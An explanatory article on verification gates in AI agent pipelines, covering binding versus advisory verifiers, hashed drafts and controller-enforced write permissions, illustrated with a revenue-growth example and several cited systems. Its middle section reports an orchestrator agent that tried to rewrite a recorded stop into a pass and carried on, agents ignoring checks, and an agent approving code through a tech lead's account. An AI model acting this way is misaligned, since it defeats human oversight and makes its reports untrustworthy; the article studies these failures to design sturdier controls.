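# Verification gates in agent pipelines: making the verifier the only writer of final results

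## What is a verification gate, and what does it replace?

A verification gate is a checkpoint in a system of AI agents that every result an agent proposes must pass before it counts as final. A separate component, the verifier, decides whether the result passes. In the strict version, only the verifier has permission to write to the place where final results are stored. Engineers add gates because language models sometimes give wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, and because a system of several models can pass a wrong answer from one step to the next unchecked.

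Two looser arrangements are common. In one, nothing checks the work, and the last agent to finish delivers the answer. In the other, a critic comments on the answer, but the agent that wrote it may ignore the comment.

### Agents, pipelines and drafts

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition most people who build such systems would recognise. A tool is any action the model can request from the program around it, such as searching the web, opening a file or running code. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has reached the goal or the program stops the loop.

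In a pipeline, one agent's output becomes another's input. The smallest pipelines have two agents. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair in which a "Reasoner" writes a plan and an "Actor" writes the solution, and a three-agent version that adds a "Verifier" to check the answer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team of 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

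Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where prewritten code sets the steps, from agents, which choose their own. A pipeline with a verifier can combine the two. Each agent decides how to do its own part, while a controller written in ordinary code routes the work, enforces the verifier's verdict and limits how many times an agent may retry.

A draft is any result that an agent has proposed but a verifier has not let through the gate, however long or polished it is.

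The verifier may be a program or a model. A programmatic check is ordinary code with a definite outcome, such as a software test or a proof checker. A model judge is a language model asked to give a verdict on the draft. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training agent teams, the verifier is prompted to check each reasoning step, formula and conclusion, and then give one of two verdicts, "approve" or "reject". Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, reserve the word "gate" for programmatic checks and call the models "judges". In the broader sense, a gate can use either kind of verifier.

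### A growth rate with one wrong year

Suppose a user asks how fast a company's revenue grew in fiscal year 2025. A research agent finds the two revenue figures, and a calculating agent computes the growth rate and drafts the answer. If the pipeline has a gate, a verifier must then release the answer.

The company's annual report lists revenue of 460 million dollars for fiscal 2025, 400 million for 2024 and 368 million for 2023 in adjacent columns. The correct growth rate for 2025 is 460/400 − 1, or 15%. But the research agent copies 368 million from the wrong column and passes it on with the label "fiscal 2024". The calculating agent computes 460/368 − 1 and writes in its draft reply that revenue grew 25% in fiscal 2025, according to the annual report.

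The only error in this draft is the label on one figure. Both figures are real, the division is right, and the citation leads to a genuine document that contains both numbers. Ismay and Smith (2026) address similar errors in *The Monday Morning Agent*, a test of a common football claim in which one agent does the analysis and a second reviews its evidence, numbers, wording and scope. The second agent catches errors that change what a result means even when the underlying counts are correct.

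Adding more agents to do the calculation and taking a vote would not help either. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that agents can rely on the same wrong source, so a large majority may reflect a single mistake. For example, ten agents that each divide 460 by 368 will agree on 25%, even if those are the wrong figures to use.

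### The last agent delivers the answer

Common developer tools have no gate unless a developer adds one. The documentation of CrewAI, a software framework for assembling teams of agents, includes a crew much like the one in the revenue example: a researcher gathers data, an analyst works on it and a writer composes the report. The tasks run in sequence, and CrewAI returns the last task's output as the output of the whole crew. *Results*, a documentation page for OpenAI's agent toolkit, describes a property named "finalOutput", which contains the output of the last agent that ran. In a companion page, *Results and state*, OpenAI tells developers to use it for "the final answer to show the user".

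"Final" here means only that the output came last, whether or not it is right. Developers can attach checks in both toolkits, and CrewAI's version, the "guardrail", can send a failed output back to its agent for a limited number of retries. Without a check, the 25% goes to the user as soon as the calculating agent stops.

Telling an agent to check its own work helps less than one might hope. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, sorts verification into self-checks, separate verifiers and structural gates, and says self-checks are fast but miss the agent's own mistakes. In the revenue case, the calculating agent would recheck its division, find it correct and deliver the same number.

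### A critic advises

In the next arrangement, which Anthropic calls "evaluator-optimizer", one model call produces a response and another evaluates it and gives feedback in a loop. Anthropic's guide recommends this when the evaluation criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the work, for example in literary translation.

A pipeline needs a rule for what happens when the author disagrees with the verifier's feedback, however good that feedback is. In an advisory pipeline, the author can deliver the work anyway. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes this limitation in a system meant to keep agents within a written policy. The verifier gives guidance before the agent acts, and the system intercepts an unauthorised change the first time the agent attempts it. In advisory mode, however, the agent can get the change through by ignoring the guidance and immediately trying again.

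This arrangement is reasonable when the critic is often wrong or when the author has information the critic lacks. But the pipeline can log a correct objection and still release the faulty answer.

### Who may write, and what the verifier can check

With a verification gate, the author no longer decides whether to deliver a result. Two restrictions define each gate, and it helps to consider them separately because a designer can get one right and the other badly wrong.

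One restriction is on which component may put a result where users and other programs look for final results. If the component that produced the work (the author) can still write there, it can publish a result the verifier has rejected. Afoud and Wu's definition of verification therefore requires that the verdict come from a different component and that the controller enforce it, so that it is more than "advice the generator may ignore". Meiklejohn likewise describes the structural gate as "not advisory, blocking". Permissions and controller code enforce the verdict, but designers disagree about whether the verifier should compose the final text or only approve the author's.

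AgentScope, another agent framework, has a loop that follows the usual sequence. An executor agent leaves its output in a shared workspace and returns a report. The verifier compares the output with the goal and returns a result and a message. The run ends if the output passes or the verifier finds that the task is impossible. If the verifier rejects the output, the controller sends the verifier's message to the executor, which starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

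One system can use both binding and advisory findings. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes such a system for in-car assistants. Program code produces "hard" findings, which always force a revision. For example, the code blocks a call if the agent tries to use an identifier that has never appeared in the episode. Less certain findings are "advisory" and count only if a language model confirms them against the record. That model cannot overturn a hard finding.

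The other restriction is on how the verifier checks results: which documents it can open, which tools it can run, and what rule it applies to what it finds. A verifier may be the only component allowed to release results and still see only the draft. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem, in which the verifier reads the agent's own record of its work and can judge only what the agent wrote down. Tests and direct inspection of files provide evidence beyond what the agent wrote, but they do not guarantee a correct verdict.

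In the revenue example, the research agent's record reads "fiscal 2024: 368 million, annual report", which doesn't conflict with the draft. A verifier that compared only the record and the draft would miss the error, because the evidence against the draft is a column heading in the annual report. Meiklejohn makes the related point that rereading text a model has written is a weak check, whereas running the code or looking at the rendered page puts the work in a different form, where the same mistake is harder to repeat.

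A designer also has to know these limits before the pipeline runs. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of agents that follow externally written rules such as a bank's credit policy, argues that the boundary of what a verifier can check "must be settled in advance", rather than by asking a model for each action whether it is competent to judge. Ordinary code has limits too. Afoud and Wu note that a programmatic check gives the same verdict every time but misses any error that its rule does not cover. For example, a check that each revenue figure is a positive number with a source attached would pass an incorrect figure of 368 million on every run.

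### What reaches the user

The two restrictions can now vary separately. The table shows the same faulty draft going through each pipeline, once with a verifier that opens the annual report and once with one that checks only whether the answer looks plausible and cites something. In the advisory pipeline, the critic acts as the verifier.

| Pipeline | Verifier opens the annual report | Verifier asks whether the answer looks plausible and cites something |
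|---|---|---|
| No check | 25% (no verifier takes part) | 25% (no verifier takes part) |
| Advisory check | 15% if the author acts on the comment, 25% if it does not | 25% |
| Binding gate | 15% after a successful revision, otherwise no number and a reason | 25%, with the verifier's approval |

The verifier opens the report, finds 368 million under the heading for 2023, and rejects the draft, giving that as the reason. The controller returns the work to the research agent, which this time reads the correct column. The calculating agent then computes 15%, and the verifier checks the new draft and releases it. In the advisory pipeline, the critic makes the same objection. But the calculating agent did the division correctly, and the figures it received are labeled "fiscal 2025" and "fiscal 2024", as the question requires. It has no way to detect that the second label is wrong, so it has some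 reason to stand by its answer, and nothing prevents it from doing so.

The pipelines no longer differ when they use the plausibility verifier. Growth of 25% is unremarkable for an expanding company and the draft cites a source, so the critic does not object and the gate opens. The gate may even leave the user worse off than no check at all, because people are more likely to trust a figure that has passed verification. Checking that a figure looks plausible and has a citation is a weak rule, meaning a test that is only loosely related to correctness. Weak rules also occur in software. In *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*, Miranda (2026) warns of models that write tests which can never fail, so passing them does not show that the code works.

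### False acceptance, false rejection and abstention

When the plausibility verifier releases the 25%, it passes a wrong draft, which is called a false acceptance. The user then has what Afoud and Wu call a silent error, a wrong answer with no sign that anything went wrong. The pipeline without a check also delivers a silent error, but no component has approved that answer.

The opposite mistake is a false rejection, in which the verifier rejects a correct draft. Suppose the research agent had read the right column and the calculating agent had drafted 15% but left out the citation. The plausibility verifier would reject the correct answer because the citation was missing. A verifier that opens sources can also reject a correct answer, because companies sometimes restate earlier results. If last year's annual report had put 2024 revenue at 410 million and the company had later corrected it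 to 400 million, a verifier that opened the older report would find a mismatch and reject the correct 15%.

A verifier can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If it rejected the 25% figure because it "seems high", it would keep a wrong answer from the user, but the research agent would get no information about the column it misread and might well submit the same number again.

Abstention is an outcome of a whole run rather than a verdict on a single draft. The pipeline returns "no accepted answer" and states why. In Afoud and Wu's proposed design, every run ends with either an accepted answer or an abstention, and the output also identifies the stage of the last rejection and the evidence the verifier inspected. For the revenue question, an abstention might report that three drafts in a row used fiscal 2023 revenue as the base. A user who reads that can quickly finish the job using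 the annual report.

An abstention is the right result if all the drafts were wrong. But if one draft gave the correct 15% and the verifier rejected it because of the outdated report, the user has lost a good answer.

The verifier can also abstain because of a malfunction, for example when a dead link prevents it from opening the annual report. A fail-closed gate then releases nothing. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* does not count crashes, malformed outputs or unavailable checks as evidence in a draft's favor. AgentScope deducts one of the executor's attempts for a refusal but not for a malfunction.

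## How is the verifier's exclusive right to release results enforced?

Permissions and a small amount of ordinary code enforce the verifier's exclusive right to release results. The agents that produce drafts have no permission to write to the store of final results. The controller does, but its code writes a draft there only after the verifier has accepted it. In most of the systems below, the verifier is therefore the sole writer only indirectly, because the controller writes the results that the verifier accepts.

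### From draft to final result

The cycle begins when the author submits a draft with its evidence. For the revenue question, the submission would contain the question, the proposed reply, the two revenue figures and the page of the annual report they came from. The controller copies all of this to a place where the author cannot edit it and computes a hash of the copy, which is a short string that a standard function such as SHA-256 derives from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

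The verifier examines the frozen copy and accepts or rejects it, with reasons. If it accepts, the controller writes that copy to the final store. If it rejects, the controller sends the reasons to the author, whose next draft gets a new hash and a new check. Once the author has used up its attempts, the controller returns an abstention that includes the last reasons. In pseudocode:

```
attempts = 0
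feedback = none
while attempts < LIMIT:
    draft, evidence = author(task, feedback)
    package = freeze(task, draft, evidence)   # the author cannot edit this copy
    id = SHA256(package)
    verdict = verifier(package, id)
    if verdict is missing, malformed or names another id:
        return ABSTAIN("no valid verdict")
    if verdict.decision == ACCEPT:
        final_store.write(package)            # only the controller may do this
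        return package
    feedback = verdict.reasons
    attempts = attempts + 1
return ABSTAIN(feedback)
```

Only one line of code writes to the store, and it runs only after the verifier accepts a result. If the verifier crashes or returns unreadable output, the run ends without releasing a result, so the gate fails closed.

Limiting the number of attempts saves money and lowers the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong draft. If the verifier accepts a wrong draft 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, an author that keeps submitting wrong drafts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of having one accepted within twenty attempts.

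### Why an instruction is not enough

A developer could instead tell the agents, in their prompts, not to publish anything before the verifier approves it. Such instructions do have an effect. In a pilot by Qu and colleagues, a coding agent went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't say what was in scope, and in none when it did. But if an agent ignores the instruction, the result goes out, whereas an agent without write permission gets an error message when it tries to publish. In a paper on the coding framework Consort, Kevin Hartman calls the weaker, prompt-based approach enforcement by persuasion, as opposed to controls that the agent cannot edit.

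Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, use this distinction to audit a workflow that relies almost entirely on persuasion. The workflow runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the audit covers nine pieces of work in seven projects, from a Fortran solver to technical books. An orchestrator agent assigns tasks to an executor agent, which may change only the files listed in its task. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and records the outcome. It must stop work if a file that no task listed has changed, but the orchestrator itself decides whether to stop.

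The logs contain 247 such checks. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of them, and the check stopped the work in four. Six of the 11 came from a cloud-sync program, and three from changes that the humans had requested or authorised during the work. In one case, the orchestrator recorded that the work had to stop, then within seconds used a script to try to change that entry to a pass. The script altered the wrong row, so the original entry survived, but the orchestrator went on to the next block without hearing from the humans. In three other cases, it noted a reason and carried on. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean, so 11 is an undercount.

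The executor mostly kept to its declared files, and the check caught the one undeclared change it left in the folder. The audit had no comparison group, and the two people who ran it had designed the workflow and were its only users, so it cannot show how much a stricter control would have helped. Still, a single attempt shows that an agent with write access to the record of verdicts may use it to change a verdict. Abdo and Brom suggest having the tooling run the checks and impose stops that the model cannot continue past or rewrite, but they have not tested this.

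Retry limits need the same protection. Abdo and Brom cite work by Dhruv and colleagues in which loops between an author agent and a reviewer agent ran past their limits when those limits appeared only in the prompt. One loop reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30.

Restricting release permission to the verifier also fails to protect results if the author can use the verifier's account. Adam Manji ran a twelve-week study at a fintech startup that required someone other than the author to approve each code change. Of the 263 changes that went into the main codebase after the rule took effect, 71 were approved only by an agent using the tech lead's account. The approval check worked as built, but the agent had access to an account that could satisfy it. A verifier therefore needs its own credentials, stored where the author cannot reach them.

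Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) examined a similar problem for the US Air Force in computers whose users had different security clearances. The operating systems of the time had controls, but their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental. A hostile user who could program the machine could modify the operating system and switch the controls off. Anderson concluded that there was little chance of making such a system secure afterwards, and that the controls also had to cover the parts of the operating system that act on a user's behalf. Likewise, if an agent cannot write to the final store but can run a script that does, the controls must cover the script too.

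The design associated with Anderson's study is the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to access protected data, that users cannot tamper with, and that is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. A controller like the one above can meet all three requirements for writes to the final store, but a model judge cannot meet the third because nobody can test a language model exhaustively. So it makes sense to keep the write permission in the controller's few lines of code and have the model supply only the verdict.

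### One verdict, one version

If the verdict includes a hash of the accepted text, the controller can recompute the hash before publishing and detect any change. Suppose the verifier accepts "Revenue grew 15% in fiscal 2025", and the author then adds "and should grow as fast next year". If the controller stores the verdict only under the task's name, it may publish the longer sentence as if the verifier had accepted it. The hash check matters most when the verifier runs as a separate service, because several versions of a draft may exist by the time a verdict arrives.

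The hash should cover everything the verdict depends on. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a research system that identifies each mathematical claim by such a hash. Ansatz computes SHA-256 over the problem, the statement, its proof, the earlier results the proof relies on, and a glossary, and keeps the first 16 hexadecimal characters. Before hashing, it sorts the lists and standardizes the spacing so that differences in order or spacing don't produce a new identifier.

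Two details of this scheme would need changing for the revenue pipeline. Ansatz leaves bibliographic details out of the hash so that someone can correct a citation without disturbing the claims built on it. In the revenue pipeline the citation is the evidence, so the hash would need to include it. Otherwise an author could swap the citation after the check without changing the identifier. Ansatz also keeps only 16 hexadecimal characters of the hash, or 64 bits. That is enough to avoid accidental duplicates, but someone trying to make two documents with the same identifier could expect to succeed after roughly 2^32 (four billion) tries, which is feasible on ordinary hardware. A gate that has to withstand deliberate swaps should keep the whole hash.

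The workflow in the audit compared file sizes and modification times instead of hashes, and it produced both a false alarm and a missed change. Work stopped after the cloud-sync program set the modification times of two scripts to earlier values, although their sizes had not changed. A human's online edit to a book chapter went undetected because a running task had already declared that it would change that file.

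Even an unchanged draft can become wrong while it waits. If the company restates its 2024 revenue after the check, the hash still matches but the 15% may no longer be correct. Ansatz handles the equivalent case by checking, before verification and again at the moment of writing, that nobody has withdrawn a result the new claim depends on. In *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, Nguyen and Tran (2026) prohibit their system from blending old and new records once a hash fails to match or a record turns out to be stale. They also prohibit an agent from filling in the formal claim after its answer has gone out.

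### VReAct's four conditions

Afoud and Wu define verification by four conditions, and their proposed architecture, VReAct, shows what meeting all four would require. The first two are externality, which means that the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the result, and authority, which means that the controller enforces the verdict.

A verifier can formally satisfy the externality condition without being fully independent of the author. Afoud and Wu prefer a separate model as the verifier, but their definition also allows a fresh call to the same model with restricted input. They used such calls in their pilot and concede that this violates the condition "in spirit while satisfying it in letter", because the judge shares the author's blind spots. A fresh call can still be much stricter than self-review. When Jiang and colleagues had Ansatz's agents review their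 own claims, the agents rejected 3 of 831. A separate verifier then re-examined 206 of the claims that had passed and rejected 20, or about 10%. The sample was partly hand-picked, so the rate among all passed claims may differ, but self-review had plainly been too lenient.

The third condition, pairing, requires each verifier to check work at exactly one level of the task. VReAct has three levels: the user's requirements, the plan that divides the task into parts, and the individual steps. One verifier checks each step's output, another checks whether the outputs fit together as planned, and a third checks the final answer against the request. The level at which a draft fails shows where to restart.

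Afoud and Wu illustrate this with a bug that makes a program lose the time zone from its timestamps. An agent edits two files, and each edit passes its own tests, but together they break three older tests written for the previous format. Sending the last edit back to its author would achieve little, because the edit already follows the plan. The controller returns to the plan instead, and the agents redo only the edits that depend on the part that changed. In the revenue pipeline, a step-level verifier with access to the annual report would check the 368 million figure against the instruction "find revenue for fiscal 2024" and reject it before the calculating agent started work.

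The last condition, bounded termination, limits the number of rejections at each level. When a level reaches its limit, the run ends in an abstention that names the level, such as "failed at R1, edit 2, patch does not apply", where R1 is the check on individual steps. Ordinary code counts the rejections and decides every transition, so the run must end whatever the models do, as long as each model call has a time limit.

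VReAct also extends the gate to the system's memory. Most agents keep a transcript of everything they have tried, so a rejected figure can reappear later as if it were established. In VReAct, memory changes only through a verdict. An acceptance adds the result and a pointer to its evidence to a "success ledger". A rejection adds an entry to a "failure index" that records which check failed and why. An agent that retries a step sees only the failures for that step, and the controller can stop a run when the same failure keeps recurring.

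So far this memory exists only as a specification. In the pilot, a version with checks and no planner answered eight of ten questions, but the pilot kept a conventional transcript and left out the plan-level verifier. It is still unknown whether memory written only by verdicts helps in practice.

### Eleven conditions for "done"

VReAct is mostly a design, whereas Nguyen and Tran describe a running system. Their agents can claim that a task is complete, but a read-only verifier decides whether the claim counts. It accepts a claim c only if eleven conditions all hold:

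Accept(c) = 1 if φ1 ∧ φ2 ∧ … ∧ φ11, and 0 otherwise.

The conditions fall into four groups:

- **The claim.** The shared record of the task matches its current objective and success criteria (φ1), and the agent has filed a claim that the work is done, not partly done (φ2).
- **The check.** Verification ran in the required mode (φ3), the evidence reaches a required minimum (φ4), and nobody is relying on outdated information (φ6).
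- **Responsibility.** The record clearly names who owns the task and who is accountable for it (φ5), and any escalation of a difficult task went first to a diagnostic reviewer (φ8).
- **Open problems.** There is no unresolved obstacle (φ7), no serious warning that someone has neither dealt with nor explicitly dismissed (φ9), no recovery still in progress (φ10) and no active veto (φ11).

If any condition fails, the system withholds the claim. It labels the outcome "blocked" if the agents can still repair the work and "failed" if they cannot safely continue. It uses a third label, "skipped", for claims that the verifier did not release and the system has not yet routed anywhere, so that they stay in the records.

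Most of these conditions are procedural. They make it hard for an agent to declare its work finished without filing a claim or while a known problem is open. Only φ4 directly concerns whether the work is correct, and its usefulness depends on the minimum the designer sets. If a cited source is enough to meet that minimum, the mistaken 25% growth rate can satisfy all eleven conditions.

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in acceptance. They caution that this is not a success rate. Each event is one verification, so a task that the verifier first blocks and later accepts is counted twice. Nobody independently established how many of the accepted claims were correct, and a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

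The sample also doesn't represent ordinary use. Of its 1,801 events, including one with no recorded outcome, 1,784 came from tests, drills and other non-production activity, and 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting. The verifier accepted nine of the 17 production events and blocked eight. That split is very different from the 99.5% figure, though 17 events are too few to say much about the agents or the verifier.

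Coverage, the share of finished tasks that went through the gate, is also unknown. The logs contain 69 production tasks, of which 11 had at least one verification event, but they do not show how many of the other 58 reached the point where they needed one. All four production tasks that the system recorded as completed had a verification event. This is consistent with a gate that cannot be bypassed, but four cases are too few to establish that. Nguyen and Tran did not run the same tasks without the gate, so their figures cannot show whether it improved results.

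Nguyen and Tran's system shows why a checker should not get binding authority automatically. The system has a second, automated checker that ran in the background without power to stop anything. It flagged 518 claims as risky, but only two of those flags were right. If its verdicts had been binding, it would have held up hundreds of claims for no good reason. Nguyen and Tran have kept it advisory.

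### Admission to a shared store of proofs

The systems described so far mainly place the gate at the end of a task. Mathematical research systems place one before every intermediate result, because later proofs build on earlier ones. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several worker agents search for proofs in parallel and share a "fact graph". Each fact is a statement with a proof that the verifier has accepted, and is linked to the earlier facts its proof uses.

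A worker submits one statement at a time, with its proof and the identifiers of the facts it relies on. A fresh instance of the verifier, with no memory of earlier submissions, checks the proof and can follow those identifiers into the graph of accepted facts. If it finds a gap, the worker revises and resubmits. If it accepts the proof, the statement joins the graph as a fact that every other worker may use without proving it again. Plans, failed attempts and advice from a stronger model go into a separate memory, and workers may not treat them as proven. Even the main agent, which directs the search, cannot put unverified mathematics into the graph.

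The largest run produced 3,157 facts in about five days, and the final theorem rested on 664 of them. If each fact independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance that at least one of the 664 was wrong would be about 49%. Liu and colleagues report only a handful of verifier errors across six case studies. Most occurred because the verifier relies on published references, some of which were faulty. In one case, human experts noticed that a definition in a cited paper was wrong, and the system withdrew the facts that depended on it.

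A paper based on correct facts can still contain errors, because when Danus turns its facts into prose, it compresses steps and adds connecting arguments that no verifier has seen. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the manuscript as a new draft and send all of it through the verifier. In one case, the draft misstated a key lemma although the underlying facts were sound. The verifier rejected the draft, and the system repaired the text without human help.

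However, the verifier decides only whether a proof is correct, while the main agent decides whether the proved statement is the one the user asked for. In the five-day run, the system announced that it had finished, and human experts then pointed out that it had solved the problem over the rational numbers when the question had asked for integers. VReAct's third verifier targets this kind of mistake by comparing the final answer with the original request.

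Danus also sets no fixed number of rounds, so it does not meet VReAct's condition of bounded termination. For an open problem that may take days, a small budget of rounds would end most searches too early. But without a limit, a worker can keep resubmitting variations of a flawed proof, so it is even more important that the verifier rarely accepts one.

Ansatz builds on the fact-graph idea and describes the admission procedure in more detail. Software called the gateway stands between the agents and the store. When a worker submits a claim, the gateway runs some automatic checks and calls a fresh verifier. If the verdict is "correct", the gateway tries to write the claim to the store. The claim becomes a fact only if that write succeeds, and the gateway logs the verdict either way. After a timeout or an unreadable verdict, the gateway does not admit the claim.

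Only workers can submit claims, and only the main agent can revoke facts. The "curator", an agent that rates which lines of research look promising, can do neither, so a high rating cannot turn a conjecture into a fact. The verifier's only tool at the gateway is a search of published theorems, and an agent with an unrecognised role gets only that tool too.

Jiang and colleagues state that if the store starts empty, every addition goes through the standard gateway and the writes succeed, then every fact in the store has an accepting verdict from a separate call to the verifier. They add that this guarantee describes the admission mechanism, "not verifier soundness", so the verdicts may still be wrong.

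The guarantee also depends on agents having no other route to the store. Jiang and colleagues note that the role permissions apply to the gateway's tools and do not isolate the file system, so an agent that could open the underlying files might be able to add a fact directly. The store rejects claims that rest on withdrawn facts, but it does not check whether the other facts a claim cites exist or whether two claims rely on each other. Those checks are left to the agents' workflow, so the system still relies partly on the persuasion that the gateway was meant to replace.

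### When the check and the write are the same act

Edinburgh LCF, an older system, shows what a stronger guarantee requires. It was a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct formal proofs, and its users could write their own proof-finding procedures in a programming language named ML. Robin Milner's design made "theorem" a protected data type, so only a small, fixed set of functions, the logic's axioms and rules of inference, could create a value of that type.

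*LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the preface to LCF's 1979 manual: however complex a user's procedure, "all values of type thm must be theorems". A badly written procedure might run forever or give up, but could not produce a false theorem, because it could obtain theorems only by applying valid rules. LCF also no longer needed to store whole proofs, which had tended to fill its memory.

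In LCF, applying a valid rule creates the theorem, so the same few functions do the checking and the writing, and there is no separate verdict that an agent could forge, ignore or attach to the wrong version. People still have to trust that the logic is consistent and that those functions implement it correctly, but the functions contain far less code than all the procedures users might write. The method works only where someone can state the rules of correctness precisely enough to program them. For a claim such as "the annual report supports this growth rate", a pipeline usually has to rely on a verifier's judgement, and the gate can guarantee only that the verifier made a judgement and the pipeline obeyed it.

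## Should the verifier write the final result or only approve it?

A gate lets the verifier decide whether a result is released, but the designer must still choose who writes the final text. Existing systems divide these two jobs in at least four ways. The table shows how each handles the faulty revenue draft, with its 25% growth rate. In every row, a checker opens the annual report.

| Division of authority | Who composes the final text | Who decides on release | What happens to the 25% draft |
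|---|---|---|---|
| Writing verifier | Verifier | Verifier | The verifier writes and releases a new answer, 15% |
| Approving verifier | Author | Verifier | The verifier rejects 25%, the author redrafts, and the verifier approves 15% |
| Checkers and a central updater | Author | Updater, using the checkers' records | One record confirms the division, another reports the wrong year, and the updater refuses the claim |
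| Advisory reviewer | Author | Author | The reviewer reports the wrong year, and the author decides whether to act on it |

### A verifier that writes the answer

In the three-agent mathematics workflow of Chen and colleagues, the Verifier writes the final answer. They prompt the Actor to give a candidate solution and "leave the final checked answer to the Verifier". The Verifier receives the question, the Reasoner's plan and the Actor's solution, and is prompted to cross-check the solution before answering, either by another method or by putting the result back into the problem. The scoring program reads only the last message, so the Actor's answer counts only if the Verifier repeats it.

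A verifier with this much freedom may solve the problem again. Chen and colleagues measured how much the Reasoner's opening plan mattered by substituting alternative plans and rerunning the rest of the workflow. The variance in success rate between plans was 0.077 when the Actor gave the final answer and 0.014 when the Verifier gave it. Two four-step workflows without a Verifier fell in between, at 0.031 and 0.025, so the extra step alone does not obviously explain the drop. The Verifier may have reworked the problem and depended less on what it received, but they did not design the experiment to test that.

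These experiments also do not show whether letting the verifier write the final result improves the answers. The two-agent and three-agent workflows differ in the number of steps as well as agents, and Chen and colleagues did not test a Verifier that could only approve.

### A verifier that only approves

In the mathematics pipeline of *Dr. MAS*, a solver works with a verifier that can only approve or reject its answers. An approved answer becomes the final result unchanged. After a rejection, the solver tries again, with a limit of two rounds. The solver's prompt includes the verifier's output, so the solver can read the whole review as well as the one-word verdict.

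Trained with the same standard method, these pairs scored 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points higher than a single agent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. So a verifier can help without writing any of the answer, although some of the gain may come from the solver's second attempt.

*Dr. MAS* also describes a search pipeline in which the "verifier" agent instead decides whether the team has gathered enough information to answer the question. Once it approves, a separate agent writes the answer, and no component checks it. In the revenue example, such a verifier could correctly decide that the annual report is sufficient, and the answering agent could then read the wrong column. The approval would not cover that error, because it applies only to text that already exists.

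### Checkers that file records

*EULER* (Ren, 2026) splits the authority among more components. EULER is a multi-agent system that works on open mathematical conjectures, often by translating a conjecture into another branch of mathematics (Ren calls this a "bridge"), studying it there and carrying the result back. A proof can be valid in the other field and still fail to settle the original conjecture, for example because the translation added an assumption.

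EULER therefore has several checkers, none of which can declare a conjecture solved. Each files a record stating what it checked, in which version and with what result. A central updater combines the records and is the only component that changes the official state of a claim. Ren's table of roles, in slightly simplified form, gives each role a narrow right to make changes:

| Role | What it delivers | What it may change |
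|---|---|---|
| Controller | The next task, its budget and any reason to stop | Task queues and quotas |
| Exploration worker | A proof sketch, a possible counterexample or a proposed bridge | Nothing official: it can only create candidates |
| Target checker | A record of whether the result holds in the other field | Evidence about that result |
| Bridge checker | A finding on whether the translation preserves what the argument needs | The status of the bridge and its dependencies |
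| Independent replayer | A fresh run of the program or formal proof | Machine-checked evidence |
| Source reviewer | A judgement on whether the evidence covers the original conjecture | A proposed conclusion |
| Central updater | A decision to admit, withdraw or update a claim | The official state of all claims |

Ren defines a role by its permissions, inputs and required output, so a developer can replace the underlying model without changing anyone's authority. The updater admits a candidate c only if six tests all pass:

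admit(c) = contract(c) ∧ scope(c) ∧ deps(c) ∧ evidence(c) ∧ semantic(c) ∧ compose(c).

The tests cover the version of the statement, the objects it applies to, the earlier results it depends on, and the evidence for it. They also check whether any translation kept its meaning and whether partial results add up to the whole claim. Requirements vary by type of claim. A finite counterexample may need only a successful rerun and a check of its assumptions, while a general theorem usually needs independent mathematical review.

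Separate records preserve information that a single "verified" label would hide. Ren cites a study of 400 graduate-level mathematical statements that a system had translated into a formal language. Of the translations, 89.5% compiled, but reviewers agreed that only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. The revenue draft can likewise pass one check and fail another. A program that reruns 460/368 − 1 can correctly report 25%, while a checker that reads the column headings reports that 368 million is not the 2024 figure. The updater needs both records to pass, so it refuses the claim, and the author can use the second record to find the mistake.

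EULER proved ten of 120 recent conjectures and refuted three. It also reached three wrong conclusions about original conjectures, which human reviewers rejected before the system could admit them as verified. Ren's controlled comparisons tested other parts of the design, including the lightweight early tests of each bridge, and did not measure what the central updater contributed. The updater still relies on its checkers. If the checker that reads the annual report makes the same mistake as the research agent, their records will match and the updater will admit the incorrect figure of 25%.

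### An author that remains the only writer

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, lets the agent that writes the code keep control of it. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a loop in which Devin writes code and a second agent, Devin Review, looks for bugs. Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of code changes), about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. Devin decides which findings to act on, and the two agents usually go through this loop before a person opens the pull request.

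The reviewer starts without Devin's working history. Yan says this helps because the reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may flag a choice that Devin accepted because the user asked for it. Yan's second reason is that the reviewer has less text to process, and models tend to reason less well as their context grows. Devin has the user's requests and uses them to filter the reviewer's findings, which prevents endless revision, work outside the task and changes that go against the user's instructions.

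These figures come from the vendor and count the bugs that the reviewer found. Yan gives no false-alarm rate and does not compare the finished code with code that Devin wrote without a reviewer.

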